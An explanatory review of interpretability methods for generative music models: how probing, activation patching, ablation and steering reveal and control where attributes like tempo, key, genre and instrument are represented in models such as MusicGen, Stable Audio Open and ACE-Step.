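# Activation patching and steering in generative music models: where musical attributes are represented and how far they can be controlled

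## How music models generate sound, and how their activations are read and changed

Generative music models are neural networks that produce new music, either as audio or as a list of notes. Many take a text prompt, such as "slow jazz with piano and trumpet", and return a clip that roughly matches it. To produce the clip, the network computes millions of intermediate numbers, some of which determine the clip's tempo, genre and instruments. An *activation* is the vector of these numbers that one layer computes at one position in the music. Activation patching and activation steering both change activations while the model runs. Researchers use patching mainly to find where in a network an attribute such as tempo or genre takes effect, and steering to strengthen or weaken the attribute without retraining the model.

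One reason to change a model's activations is to give users finer control. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) point out in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* that a user can ask for a fast, lively rock song but not for the same song a little slower, because an edited prompt produces a different piece. The activations are also of scientific interest because these models learn musical regularities from data. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) treat the activations as evidence about which familiar musical categories emerge from statistics alone.

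### From prompt to music in three kinds of model

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers or contain one. A transformer works on a sequence of positions, which in music stand for short slices of time or for notes, and it carries one running vector per position through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{update}_l$$

The running vector is called the *residual stream*. Because layers add to it rather than overwrite it, a vector inserted at layer 5 is normally still part of what layer 15 receives. Each layer's updates come from self-attention, which moves information between positions in the music, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each position separately. In many text-to-music models, layers also have *cross-attention*, through which the text prompt influences the music.

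MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, is an *autoregressive* model, meaning that it generates music one step at a time, with each step depending on the earlier ones. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts. A text encoder called T5 turns a prompt such as "slow jazz with piano and trumpet" into a list of vectors. A separate audio compressor, EnCodec, defines the tokens that the transformer generates. It cuts sound into 50 frames a second and describes each 20-millisecond frame with four *codec tokens*, each an entry from a codebook of 2,048. The first token gives the coarsest description of the frame, and each later token encodes the error that remains after the previous ones. Thirty seconds of music takes 1,500 steps. At each step the transformer scores every entry in all four codebooks and, for each codebook, draws one of the 250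 highest-scoring entries. Each codebook runs one step behind the previous one, so step 10 chooses the first token of frame 10, the second of frame 9, the third of frame 8 and the fourth of frame 7. When the sequence is complete, EnCodec's decoder turns it into a waveform.

Singh and colleagues note that a listener can hardly hear anything in 20 milliseconds. Attributes such as tempo have to extend over many positions, so researchers who study them tend to average activations over time or intervene at every step.

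Cross-attention is worth following in slightly more detail, because several experiments intervene exactly there. At each position in the music, the layer computes a *query* vector from the residual stream. Each piece of the prompt supplies a *key* and a *value*. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream:

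$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key and $W_O$ is a learned output matrix. The queries depend on the music so far, but the keys and values depend only on the prompt, so an experimenter can give one layer the keys and values of a different prompt and leave every other layer with the original. One variant, MusicGen-Melody, has no cross-attention to the text. It places the prompt at the front of the music sequence, so its self-attention layers process the prompt and music together. Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025) used this variant in *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*.

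MusicGen also relies on *classifier-free guidance*, a way of making the output follow the prompt more closely. During training the developers removed the prompt 20% of the time, so the model can generate with or without one. During generation it does both in parallel and exaggerates the difference:

$$s = s_{\text{without}} + w\,(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}})$$

With MusicGen's guidance scale of $w = 3$, a token that scores 1.0 without the prompt and 1.4 with it ends up at 2.2. Because guidance combines two runs, a vector can be added to the activations of either run or both. Suppose the vector raises a token's score by 0.2 in whichever run receives it. Adding it to both runs raises the final score by 0.2. Adding it only to the run with the prompt raises the final score by 0.6, and adding it only to the run without the prompt lowers the final score by 0.4. Facchiano and colleagues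 added the vector to both runs after finding that this gave better and more stable music.

*Diffusion* models generate a whole clip at once from the prompt by removing noise over many steps. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, Stability AI's model of the same name. An autoencoder, a network that compresses audio and reconstructs it, represents stereo sound as 21.5 vectors a second, each with 64 continuous numbers. Generation starts from random numbers in that format. A transformer with about a billion parameters estimates which part of them is noise, and a solver removes some of it. After 100 rounds, the autoencoder's decoder turns the result into up to 47 seconds of audio. Every transformer block contains cross-attention to the T5 encoding of the prompt, so "slow jazz" enters at every block in every round. The guidance scale is 7.0, and it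 multiplies differences between noise estimates, whereas MusicGen's multiplies differences between token scores.

MusicGen generates music in time order, so second 20 does not exist yet while the model is working on second 3. A diffusion model starts with the whole clip as noise and refines all of it at every denoising step. To identify one activation in a diffusion model, a researcher therefore has to specify the denoising step as well as the layer and the time frame.

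*ACE-Step* (Gong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a *flow-matching* model, a close relative of diffusion models that this report groups with them. Its network predicts a velocity, the direction and rate at which each number should change to turn noise into music, and the model generates music by following these velocities in small steps. It compresses a spectrogram to about 10.8 frames a second and feeds text, lyrics and a singer's voice profile into the transformer through cross-attention. The newer *Stable Audio 3* (2026) still takes in text through cross-attention, so researchers could repeat the cross-attention experiments from older systems on it.

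*Symbolic* models generate notes, which a synthesiser or a player turns into sound. *Multitrack Music Transformer* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that produces one note per step as a tuple of six values: event type, beat, position within the beat, pitch, duration and instrument. With twelve positions to a beat, (note, 3, 6, 60, 12, piano) is a middle C on the piano that starts halfway through beat 3 and lasts one beat. The model accepts no text, so a user can only convey parts of the example prompt by other means. They can list piano and trumpet as the instruments, and supply some opening beats in a jazz style for the model to continue. They cannot specify "slow", because the developers discarded tempo from the training data. Some symbolic models do accept text captions, but interpretability studies of symbolic models have mostly contrasted musical passages, whereas studies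 of audio models contrast prompts.

Recent systems mix the families. According to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), ACE-Step 1.5 uses a language model to write a structured plan and a diffusion transformer to make the audio. YuE2, studied in *Music Circuit* (Yu, Ma and Xia, 2026), combines all three families. It first writes a score in ABC notation (a plain-text format for melodies), then predicts music tokens one at a time, then renders them as sound by flow matching. To find where such a system represents style, researchers must identify the stage before the layer.

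### Probing, patching, ablation and steering

A researcher can do four basic things with an activation, and an example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Real activations are long (2,048 numbers in the largest MusicGen model that Singh and colleagues examined), but suppose that one layer's activation has only two numbers. The prompt "slow jazz with piano and trumpet" gives (2, 1) at that layer, and the same prompt with "fast" in place of "slow" gives (5, 3).

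*Probing* reads activations without changing the run. The researcher collects activations from many clips with known labels and trains a small predictor, the *probe*, to recover the label. Here the probe could simply answer "fast" if the first number exceeds 3.5. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about tempo in a form that a simple predictor can extract, but not that the model uses the information. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this objection about language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, arguing that the evidence is correlational and that a representation may coincidentally contain information that plays no part in the output.

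*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation saved from another. The researcher runs the fast prompt, saves its activation (5, 3), starts the slow prompt, writes (5, 3) over (2, 1), and lets the computation continue. If the music comes out faster, changing this activation affects the tempo. The two prompts are a *counterfactual prompt pair*, which means they differ only in the attribute under study. A slow/fast pair may locate the layers that handle tempo, but it can't be used to find where "jazz" is represented, because jazz is the same in both runs.

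The result of a patch also depends on which run is patched. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two tests that are easily confused. Writing the fast activation into the slow run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to make the music fast, while writing the slow activation into the fast run tests whether the fast activation was *necessary*. If two layers each carry the tempo and either one is enough, putting a slow activation into one of them changes nothing, because the other still carries "fast". A researcher who ran only this test would conclude that neither layer matters. If the model instead needs both layers together, the sufficiency test shows no effect when only one layer is patched.

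Most patching studies change one site at a time, so they can miss interactions between sites, and this is hard to detect from the results. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much is missed in some idealised cases. When the connections between sites are affine (linear plus a constant), single-site patching misses 30% of the dimensions in the class of cubic interactions under study when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. Real networks are not affine throughout, so these figures do not transfer directly to music models, but finding no effect with single-site patching is clearly weaker evidence than finding a strong effect.

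*Ablation* removes an activation, usually by replacing it with zeros, so (2, 1) becomes (0, 0). Some researchers replace it with its average over many runs instead. If ablation disrupts the tempo, the output depends on that activation. But ablation removes everything the activation carried, including information common to both prompts, and according to Heimersheim and Nanda, it tends to push a network further from its usual range of values than patching does. It can also understate a component's importance, because in some language models other components take over when one is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

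*Steering* adds a direction to the activation. The difference between the two runs is (5, 3) − (2, 1) = (3, 2), and this is the *steering vector*. At a *steering strength* of 0.5 the slow run receives half of it:

$$(2, 1) + 0.5 \times (3, 2) = (3.5, 2)$$

At strength 1 the result is (5, 3), the same as patching, but the two methods give different results on any other piece of music. Suppose a third run, a string quartet, has the activation (4, 0). Patching would replace it with (5, 3) and erase whatever (4, 0) encoded about string quartets. Steering at strength 0.5 adds to the original activation, giving (5.5, 1). Steering can also go beyond both examples. Strength 2 moves the slow run to (8, 5), a value that neither prompt produced, and the decoder may well turn it into noise.

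Researchers rarely compute the vector from one pair of runs. They usually take the *difference of means*, averaging the activations of many examples on each side and subtracting one average from the other. Facchiano and colleagues used 100 prompts per side. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) steered the Multitrack Music Transformer using 1,280 musical excerpts per side, since there were no prompts to use.

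Successful steering shows that pushing activations along a direction changes the music as intended, but it is weaker evidence than patching about where an attribute is represented. A big enough push at almost any depth of the residual stream will reach the later layers, whether or not the unsteered model sets its tempo at that depth. It therefore helps to combine operations and include a control. For instance, Yu and colleagues set selected components to zero when a style tag is present, and add the style difference to the same components when the tag is absent. They then repeat both tests on the same number of randomly chosen components.

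### Where the methods came from, and one name with two uses

All four operations came to music from research on language models. Patching is based on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating direct from indirect effects. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin for them, part of the drug's effect on their health comes through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues applied the method to the language model GPT-2, treating single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) as intermediate steps like the aspirin. The probability of "he" as the next word, divided by that of "she", was about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13 after "The man said that". To measure how much of this change passed through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man".

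Two years later Meng and colleagues used a related method, called causal tracing, to look for where a language model stores facts. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, explains the standard teaching example from that line of work. The model runs once on "The Eiffel Tower is in", once on "The Colosseum is in", and once more on the Colosseum text with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation was enough to convey which landmark was named.

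Steering has a separate origin. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, showing that adding the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts could change what a language model wrote. Rimsky and colleagues then averaged this difference over many contrasting pairs, a method called contrastive activation addition. Both methods draw on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network encodes a high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. If that holds for tempo, adding more of the "fast" direction should make the music faster. Prokopiou and colleagues test this kind of prediction for pitch and note length. The hypothesis could hold for only some musical attributes.

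The term "activation patching" causes confusion in the music literature. The 2025 paper by Facchiano and colleagues has it in the title, but the method is steering. They compute a difference of means, multiply it by a strength $\lambda$, and add it to the activations to change tempo and timbre, without copying any activation from one run into another. Prokopiou and colleagues and Staniszewski and colleagues both later describe this work as activation patching. The label is more confusing in the paper by Staniszewski and colleagues because they also patch in the strict sense. They save the cross-attention keys and values from one prompt's run and insert them, one layer at a time, into the run of its counterfactual prompt.

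The loose usage has some precedent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses "activation patching" as a collective term for a set of causal interventions, including zero and mean ablation. The strict operation also has several other names, and Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. Researchers had applied it to music before the 2025 paper. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) mentions a 2024 study by Vélez Vásquez and colleagues that used interchange interventions on MusicGen to examine how it combines instruments and genres. A paper's title does not reliably show whether it replaced activations or added to them, so readers need to check the method to know what the paper demonstrated.

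### Measuring the change

In a language-model experiment, researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Paris" and "Rome". An altered music clip has no single right answer, so they analyze it with other software, whose reliability is a separate question.

Facchiano and colleagues estimate tempo in beats per minute with the beat-tracking program BeatThis. They measure brightness of timbre with the spectral centroid, the energy-weighted average frequency of the sound, which rises as the sound gets brighter. Genre has no such formula, so researchers usually use a trained audio-text model, CLAP or MuQ, to score how similar a clip is to a written description. Yu and colleagues use the CLAP *margin*, the clip's score for the target style minus its score for the best-matching other style. Staniszewski and colleagues use MuQ for genre, mood, instruments and tempo, so a "tempo effect"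 in their results refers to similarity to a text description, not beats per minute.

Notes are easier to measure. Prokopiou and colleagues average the pitches and durations in the output. Silberschein and colleagues measure harmony by labelling each generated chord with a Roman numeral for its place in the key and checking whether the first new note belongs to the target chord.

Researchers evaluate steering by both *alignment*, how strongly the wanted attribute appears afterward, and *preservation*, how much of the original music remains. Staniszewski and colleagues measure preservation with LPAPS, a learned estimate of how different two clips sound. Researchers commonly measure overall audio quality with *Fréchet audio distance* (FAD), which compares the statistics of a collection of generated clips with those of a reference collection. A rising FAD suggests that steering has damaged the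 audio. For notes, Dong and colleagues report measures including pitch-class entropy, which is high when a piece uses all twelve pitch names evenly, and scale consistency, the largest share of notes that fits any one scale.

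## Which musical attributes can be read from a model's activations

Probing has covered a wider range of musical attributes than the other three operations because it needs only labelled clips. Much of this work uses SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips that Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* In recorded music, attributes tend to occur together. If most fast pieces in a collection have a drum machine, a probe can score well on tempo by detecting drums. SynTheory reduces this problem by varying one attribute at a time and fixing or balancing the rest.

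### Seven attributes in isolation

Two of the seven SynTheory sets, tempo and time signature, are rhythmic. The tempo clips are metronome clicks at every whole number of beats per minute from 50 to 210. Each tempo is played in five click sounds with five random starting points each, which makes 4,025 clips. The time-signature clips stay at 120 beats per minute and cover eight signatures, with three amounts of reverb. The other five sets are notes, intervals, scales, chords and chord progressions. A synthesiser plays all five in the same 92 instrument sounds, so the instrument doesn't predict the label. Each scale clip runs up or down one of seven modes from one of twelve starting notes. The chord clips test only the chord's quality (major, minor, diminished or augmented), regardless of its root. The progression clips use 19 four-chord patterns in all twelve keys.

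Wei and colleagues cut each clip to four seconds and ran it, without any text, through MusicGen and through Jukebox, an older autoregressive audio model from OpenAI. They averaged each layer's activations over time to get one vector per layer for each clip, then trained a probe, a small two-layer network, on these vectors for each attribute. For tempo, they trained on the middle 70% of the range and tested on the fastest and slowest clips, so the probe had to extrapolate. They reported the best layer for each attribute.

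Probes on Jukebox averaged 0.984 across the seven attributes, and probes on the small, medium and large MusicGen models averaged 0.950, 0.914 and 0.929. Wei and colleagues also trained probes on three standard hand-designed audio descriptions: mel spectrograms (energy in each frequency band), MFCCs (a compact summary of the spectrum's shape) and chroma (energy in each of the twelve pitch classes). Probes on all three combined averaged 0.936, higher than the two larger MusicGen models. A high score on SynTheory is therefore little evidence that the transformer has computed these attributes, since most of them are about as easy to read from the sound itself.

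The exceptions are chord progressions, tempo and time signatures, where all three sizes of MusicGen beat the hand-designed features. The margin is widest for time signatures, at 0.883 to 0.911 against 0.833. Before the transformer processes them, activations from the EnCodec audio codec score 0.947 on tempo but only 0.383 on scales and 0.330 on progressions. These vectors are much shorter than the transformer's, with 128 numbers, so the transformer's processing may not account for the whole gap.

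Surprisingly, the smallest MusicGen did best. Wei and colleagues suggest that it encodes music theory more efficiently, but the way they trained their probes may be part of the reason. They used the same training settings for every transformer and didn't tune them for the larger models' longer vectors. On real recordings, the large model did better than the small one. *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) reports that genre accuracy rose from 66.2% in the small MusicGen to 71.0% in the large one, and the score for key rose from 46.6 to 58.5.

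### Attributes that are directions, and attributes that are not

A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and picks the answer with the highest score. If a network represents an attribute as a direction, a linear probe should be able to read it. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) compared a linear probe on MusicGen-large with two nonlinear probes, the two-layer network from SynTheory and a recursive feature machine (RFM). An RFM fits a nonlinear predictor, finds the directions in activation space that its predictions are most sensitive to, stretches the activations along those directions and fits again, here for 15 rounds. They later used directions from RFMs for steering.

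The table compares their results with those from the hand-designed features. The figures are accuracies, except for tempo, which is scored by R², the share of the variation in tempo that the probe predicts.

| Attribute | Guessing | Linear probe | Two-layer network | RFM, clip average | RFM, last step | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.761 | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.734 | 0.941 |
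| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.618 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.743 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.905 | 0.956 | 0.546 | 0.972 |
| Chord quality | 0.250 | 0.834 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.866 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions | 0.053 | 0.725 | 0.901 | 0.943 | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.771 | 0.833 |
| Tempo (R²) | – | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.947 |
| Average | – | 0.685 | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.776 | 0.936 |

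The linear probe does hardly better than guessing on scales, while both nonlinear probes get more than 90% right on the same model. The reason may be that some scales, such as C Ionian (the ordinary major scale) and D Dorian, contain the same seven notes and differ only in their starting note. Suppose an activation recorded only which notes had sounded, with one number per note. Across the twelve possible starting notes, every mode includes each note exactly seven times. The average activation would then be the same for Ionian and Dorian, leaving a linear probe no basis for separating them. Identifying the mode requires combining the set of notes with the starting note, which takes a nonlinear step in either the model or the probe.

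The same argument applies to chord quality, since major and minor chords also use all twelve notes equally often across the twelve roots. The linear probe reaches 0.834 on chord quality, so the model has already done much of the combining by the time it produces the activation. These linear figures may be somewhat low, because Zhao and colleagues left out logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, after some of those probes failed to converge.

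Ma and Xia (2024), in *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, also found that the quality of single chords was hard to separate linearly in MusicGen. Their probes improved substantially after they added directions for other concepts to the residual stream, and intervening on just one attention head across all layers produced a significant gain. Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Layer?*, say the added directions represent the chord's root and third, and take the result to mean that MusicGen encodes chord quality in a form that is hard to access. However, the root and third together determine whether an ordinary triad is major or minor, so some of the improvement may come from information that Ma and Xia added.

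Keys are circular, unlike tempo, because moving up twelve semitones from C leads back to C. To test whether activations reflect this structure, Kanatas and colleagues trained a linear probe to place clips on the circle of fifths, a ring of twelve keys in which neighbours share six of their seven notes. They checked whether transposing the audio by $k$ semitones rotated the predicted position by $7k/12$ of a full circle. Transposing by a fifth ($k = 7$) should rotate it by $49/12$ of a circle, which is four full turns plus one step to the neighbouring key. The layers that did best on this test also tended to do best at recognising keys, chords and pitches, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. On a ring, the direction from C to G differs from the direction from G to D, so no single vector can represent "a fifth higher" in every key.

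Instrument presence is a simpler attribute, and linear probes can detect it in a diffusion model too. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* (ICML 2026) reports strong linear directions for instruments, vocals and genre in Stable Audio Open. Nearly all the other probing evidence comes from MusicGen and similar autoregressive models.

### Attributes spread over time

Zhao and colleagues found that an autoregressive model's activation at the last step summarises a clip poorly, even though that step can draw on everything before it. RFMs trained on the last step averaged 0.776, against 0.942 for RFMs trained on the average over the clip. The score for scales fell most, from 0.956 to 0.546, and the score for intervals fell from 0.975 to 0.743. In most of the clips, both are played one note after another, and the activation at the last step mainly has to help predict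 the next 20 milliseconds.

The RFM identifies 94% of chord progressions correctly, even though averaging activations over time discards the order of events. Six of the 19 progressions use the same four chords (I, IV, V and vi) in different orders. If each position encoded only the chord sounding at that moment, these six would have nearly the same average, and a probe could get at most 14 of the 19 right, or 74%. Activations at later positions must therefore carry some information about earlier chords, which self-attention can supply. The hand-designed features reach 87%, partly because they include statistics on how the sound changes from frame to frame, so the model's advantage over them is modest.

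Tempo is harder to read from activations on real music than on the synthetic clips used for the table, where it looks like the easiest attribute. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the probing on MusicBench, a corpus of real recordings, RFMs identified notes with 75.3% accuracy and keys with 67.5%, but their normalised squared error for tempo was 0.862, and always guessing the average tempo would score about 1. The synthetic clips probably explain the difference. Four seconds of metronome contain about 3 clicks at 50 beats per minute and 14 at 210, so a probe can estimate the tempo from how much of the clip consists of clicks, which averaging over time preserves. This cue is less reliable in real recordings, where a slow song can have a busy hi-hat. The linear probe's R² of 0.972 is therefore good evidence that MusicGen has a direction for the density of clicks, but much weaker evidence that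 it has one for the beat.

### Where in the network the attributes become readable

In the SynTheory experiments, scores generally rise with depth and fall slightly near the last layers. Kanatas and colleagues studied 12 models, including the three MusicGen sizes and two sizes of YuE, a lyrics-to-song model. They fed in audio without text and trained the same small nonlinear probe on every layer for a wide range of tasks. In the autoregressive models, probes for most tasks that do not involve pitch, such as recognising genre or tracking beats, work best in a band of middle layers, which tends to narrow as models get larger. Probes for key, chord and pitch work best in the deepest layers. In models trained to fill in masked stretches of audio, the tonal tasks peak first, about 30% of the way through the network, and rhythm peaks at about 64%. The depth at which harmony is easiest to read therefore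 depends on the model's training, though Kanatas and colleagues call even these broad orderings fragile.

Other work on autoregressive models is consistent with this. Ma, Li and Xia (2024), in *Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?*, found that pitch and chord root become clearer in the deeper layers of MusicGen, and that the model retains them better than timbre and chord quality. They report the same for MERT, a masked model, which is harder to reconcile with the early tonal peak that Kanatas and colleagues found in masked models.

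Silberschein and colleagues probed Aria, a symbolic model, on Bach chorales. Mode (major or minor) is readable from layer 4, with accuracy peaking at 82.1% around layers 8 and 9. Key is hard to read until about layer 10, and accuracy reaches 65.5% at layer 15, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 keys. Most errors confuse relative keys, such as C major and A minor, which share all their notes. When they merged each such pair into one class, accuracy rose to 83.4%. Merging keys with the same home note, such as C major and C minor, did not help (65.3%). In the late layers, the linear probe seems to detect mainly which notes are in use, and the home note less reliably.

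Koo and colleagues looked within layers, training a separate linear probe on each of MusicGen-large's 1,536 attention heads (48 layers of 32 heads). Each probe used the 64 numbers that its head produces at the last time step. For instruments, they used multitrack recordings to compare each mixture with the same mixture minus one instrument, which comes close to a counterfactual pair in audio. Probe accuracy varied widely between heads in the same layer, and drums and bass were easier to detect than guitar and piano. Probes on the best head for each of four categories (vocals, bass, drums and everything else) averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a network that other researchers had trained specifically to recognise instruments.

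Only a few heads gave good results for key. For emotion, measured as the arousal that listeners attribute to a clip, most heads in the early layers performed about equally well, especially in layer 7, although the single best head was in layer 27. Heads and attributes do not match one to one. On a set of descriptive tags, the best single head scored 85.1 (area under the curve, out of 100), and choosing the best head separately for each tag raised this only to 87.2. Koo and colleagues also relied on the last time step, so given the RFM comparison, their scores may understate how much information the heads contain about slower attributes. In *SMITIN*, Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) later steered MusicGen with directions from such probes.

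In *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models*, Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024) converted layer outputs to sound instead of using probes. They generated four-second clips with MusicGen-small from prompts that named a mood, genre, instrument and tempo. They then passed the output of each of the 24 layers to EnCodec's decoder as if it came from the final layer. An audio classifier with 527 labels ranked what it detected, and the recognisability score was high when the right instrument or genre ranked near the top. Instrument scores stayed about the same through layer 19 and rose in layers 20 to 23. Scores for most genres stayed flat until a slight rise in the last layer. Electronic dance music scored high throughout but declined towards the end.

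That last result is a reason to be cautious about decoding intermediate layers. One explanation Vélez Vásquez and colleagues offer is that MusicGen's training data contain a disproportionate amount of electronic dance music. But when they listened to the intermediate clips, they heard distortion and disorder, which may simply resemble electronic dance music more than jazz or classical music. They also measured the distances between layer outputs and found the final layer very unlike all the others. Because the decoder works with output from the final layer, an unrecognisable trumpet at layer 10 may mean only that layer 10 encodes trumpets in another format. Koo and colleagues' probes could adapt to each head's format, which may be why they detected instruments well before the last few layers.

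### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Researchers ran most of these probes on recordings they fed into the model. To predict the next 20 milliseconds of a recording, an autoregressive model needs detailed information about what is sounding now, and many musical attributes can be determined from that information. A probe will be able to recover these attributes from the activations even if no later layer computes the mode "Dorian" or the key "G major".

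A flexible probe can detect an attribute that the model doesn't represent, because the probe can compute it from other information in the activations. If MusicGen's activations contain the set of notes and the starting note separately, for example, a two-layer network can combine them to identify the mode, even if MusicGen never represents the mode itself. Kanatas and colleagues cite research showing that high scores can partly reflect the probe's capacity. They add that flaws in the test data, such as the same artist appearing in both the training and test sets, can distort results on real music.

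Zhao and colleagues' steering results show that an attribute can be easy to read from activations but hard to control. Their RFMs identified scales from MusicGen-large's activations more accurately than notes (0.956 against 0.850). Yet when Zhao and colleagues added the corresponding directions during generation and raised the strength from 0.15 to 0.60, the share of clips in which a probe detected the intended note rose from 0.231 to 0.824, while the share for scales rose only from 0.154 to 0.176, with guessing at 0.143. The small increase for scales does not prove that MusicGen does not use scale information, since a single added vector works poorly for an attribute that is not a single direction, and a probe trained on bare synthetic scales may miss a Dorian flavour in a full arrangement.

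In the Aria study, a linear probe read mode (major or minor) correctly from the model's activations four times out of five. Steering along the major/minor direction cut the number of cadences that resolved to the home chord from 110 to 58, but the other resolutions scattered over many chords instead of moving to the minor one. Silberschein and colleagues infer that mode plays a limited part in the model's choice of harmony, even though the probe can read it.

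Activations can also affect the music even when classifiers cannot read the tested attributes from them. *Melodia* (2025) trained classifiers on the attention maps of the diffusion model AudioLDM 2. These maps are the weights that determine how strongly each position draws on every other. The classifiers could not identify the instrument, style or mood from the self-attention maps. But when *Melodia* reused a source clip's self-attention maps at layers 8 to 14 while changing the instrument from drums to violin, the new music kept the original beat. The maps affected rhythm, which the classifiers had not been trained to detect.

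## Finding the layers where the text prompt sets the music

Probes cannot show which layers a model relies on to follow a prompt. To find those layers, Staniszewski and colleagues gave one layer a different prompt from all the others and measured how much the music changed. They did this for every cross-attention layer in AudioLDM 2, Stable Audio Open and ACE-Step. AudioLDM 2 is built on a U-Net, an older design that compresses its representation of the clip in stages and then expands it. The other two use transformers.

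### One layer with a different prompt

The prompts come from MusicCaps, a collection of music clips with written captions. For each attribute, Staniszewski and colleagues picked captions containing a relevant keyword and had GPT-4 replace it. One caption describes a country piece with a fiddle melody, gentle guitars and a slow tempo. Its counterpart is identical except that "fast" replaces "slow". Other pairs swap female for male vocals, joyful for sorrowful moods, violin for trumpet, or reggae for metal. Each attribute has up to 256 pairs, averaging 230.

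To find the layers that make music fast, the experiment runs as follows:

1. Generate a clip from the fast prompt and save the keys and values at every cross-attention layer.
2. Generate a clip from the slow prompt, but replace the keys and values at one layer with the saved ones. All other layers still receive the slow prompt.
3. Score how well the resulting clip matches a description of fast music.
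4. Repeat for every layer and every pair, with eight random seeds each.

Because the keys and values come only from the prompt, they are the same at every denoising step. The patch therefore acts throughout generation, and the experiment does not show when the tempo becomes fixed.

The scores come from the audio-text models described earlier, CLAP for vocal gender and MuQ for everything else. Staniszewski and colleagues convert them into an *impact*, the share of the full prompt change that one layer achieves alone:

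$$\text{Impact} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{unpatched}}}{s_{\text{switched}} - s_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

Suppose the clip from the slow prompt scores 0.10 for similarity to "fast", and the clip with every layer switched to the fast prompt scores 0.30. If patching one layer raises the score to 0.20, its impact is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5. An impact of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it raised the score as much as changing the whole prompt.

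The ratio becomes unreliable when a model barely responds to a word. If the fully switched clip scored only 0.12, a chance difference of 0.01 would count as an impact of 0.5. Staniszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot locate attributes that a model cannot produce on request.

Unlike the country example, some prompt pairs also change more than the attribute being tested. The keywords for fast music include "energetic", "groovy" and "lively", and the replacements in the reggae prompts include "heavy" for "chill" and "concert" for "beach". A layer that responds to the tempo pairs may be responding partly to energy or mood. This could make tempo and mood look more alike than they are, but it probably doesn't explain why instruments and vocals share layers with them.

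### A narrow band in each model

Staniszewski and colleagues averaged each layer's impact over all the attributes and selected the layers that scored at least 0.10 as the *functional layers*. The table lists the three highest averages in each model and the layers that pass at different thresholds.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Highest average impacts | Pass at 0.05 | Pass at 0.10 | Pass at 0.20 | Pass at 0.30 |
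|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 24 | 0.49 (layer 8), 0.29 (layer 7), 0.09 (layer 6) | 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 8 |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 0.51 (layer 13), 0.22 (layer 12), 0.12 (layer 14) | 5, 6, 12, 13, 14, 19 | 12, 13, 14 | 12, 13 | 13 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 64 | 0.36 (layer 51), 0.33 (layer 45), 0.15 (layer 46) | 45, 46, 49, 50, 51 | 45, 46, 51 | 45, 51 | 45, 51 |

The result is clearest in ACE-Step, where every layer outside 6 to 8 has an average effect below 0.04. Stable Audio Open has a similar peak, but a few layers far from it also have small effects.

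The evidence for a band of functional layers late in AudioLDM 2 is good, but which layers belong to it is less certain because the paper is inconsistent. Its main text counts seven, layers 45 to 51, but its appendix lists only 45, 46 and 51 at the 0.10 threshold. Layers 47 and 48 do not reach even 0.05. An earlier version of the paper lists layers 44, 45, 50 and 51. That version seems to count from zero, since it numbers the ACE-Step layers 6 and 7, so its four would be 45, 46, 51 and 52 in the later numbering. The later version does not include layer 52.

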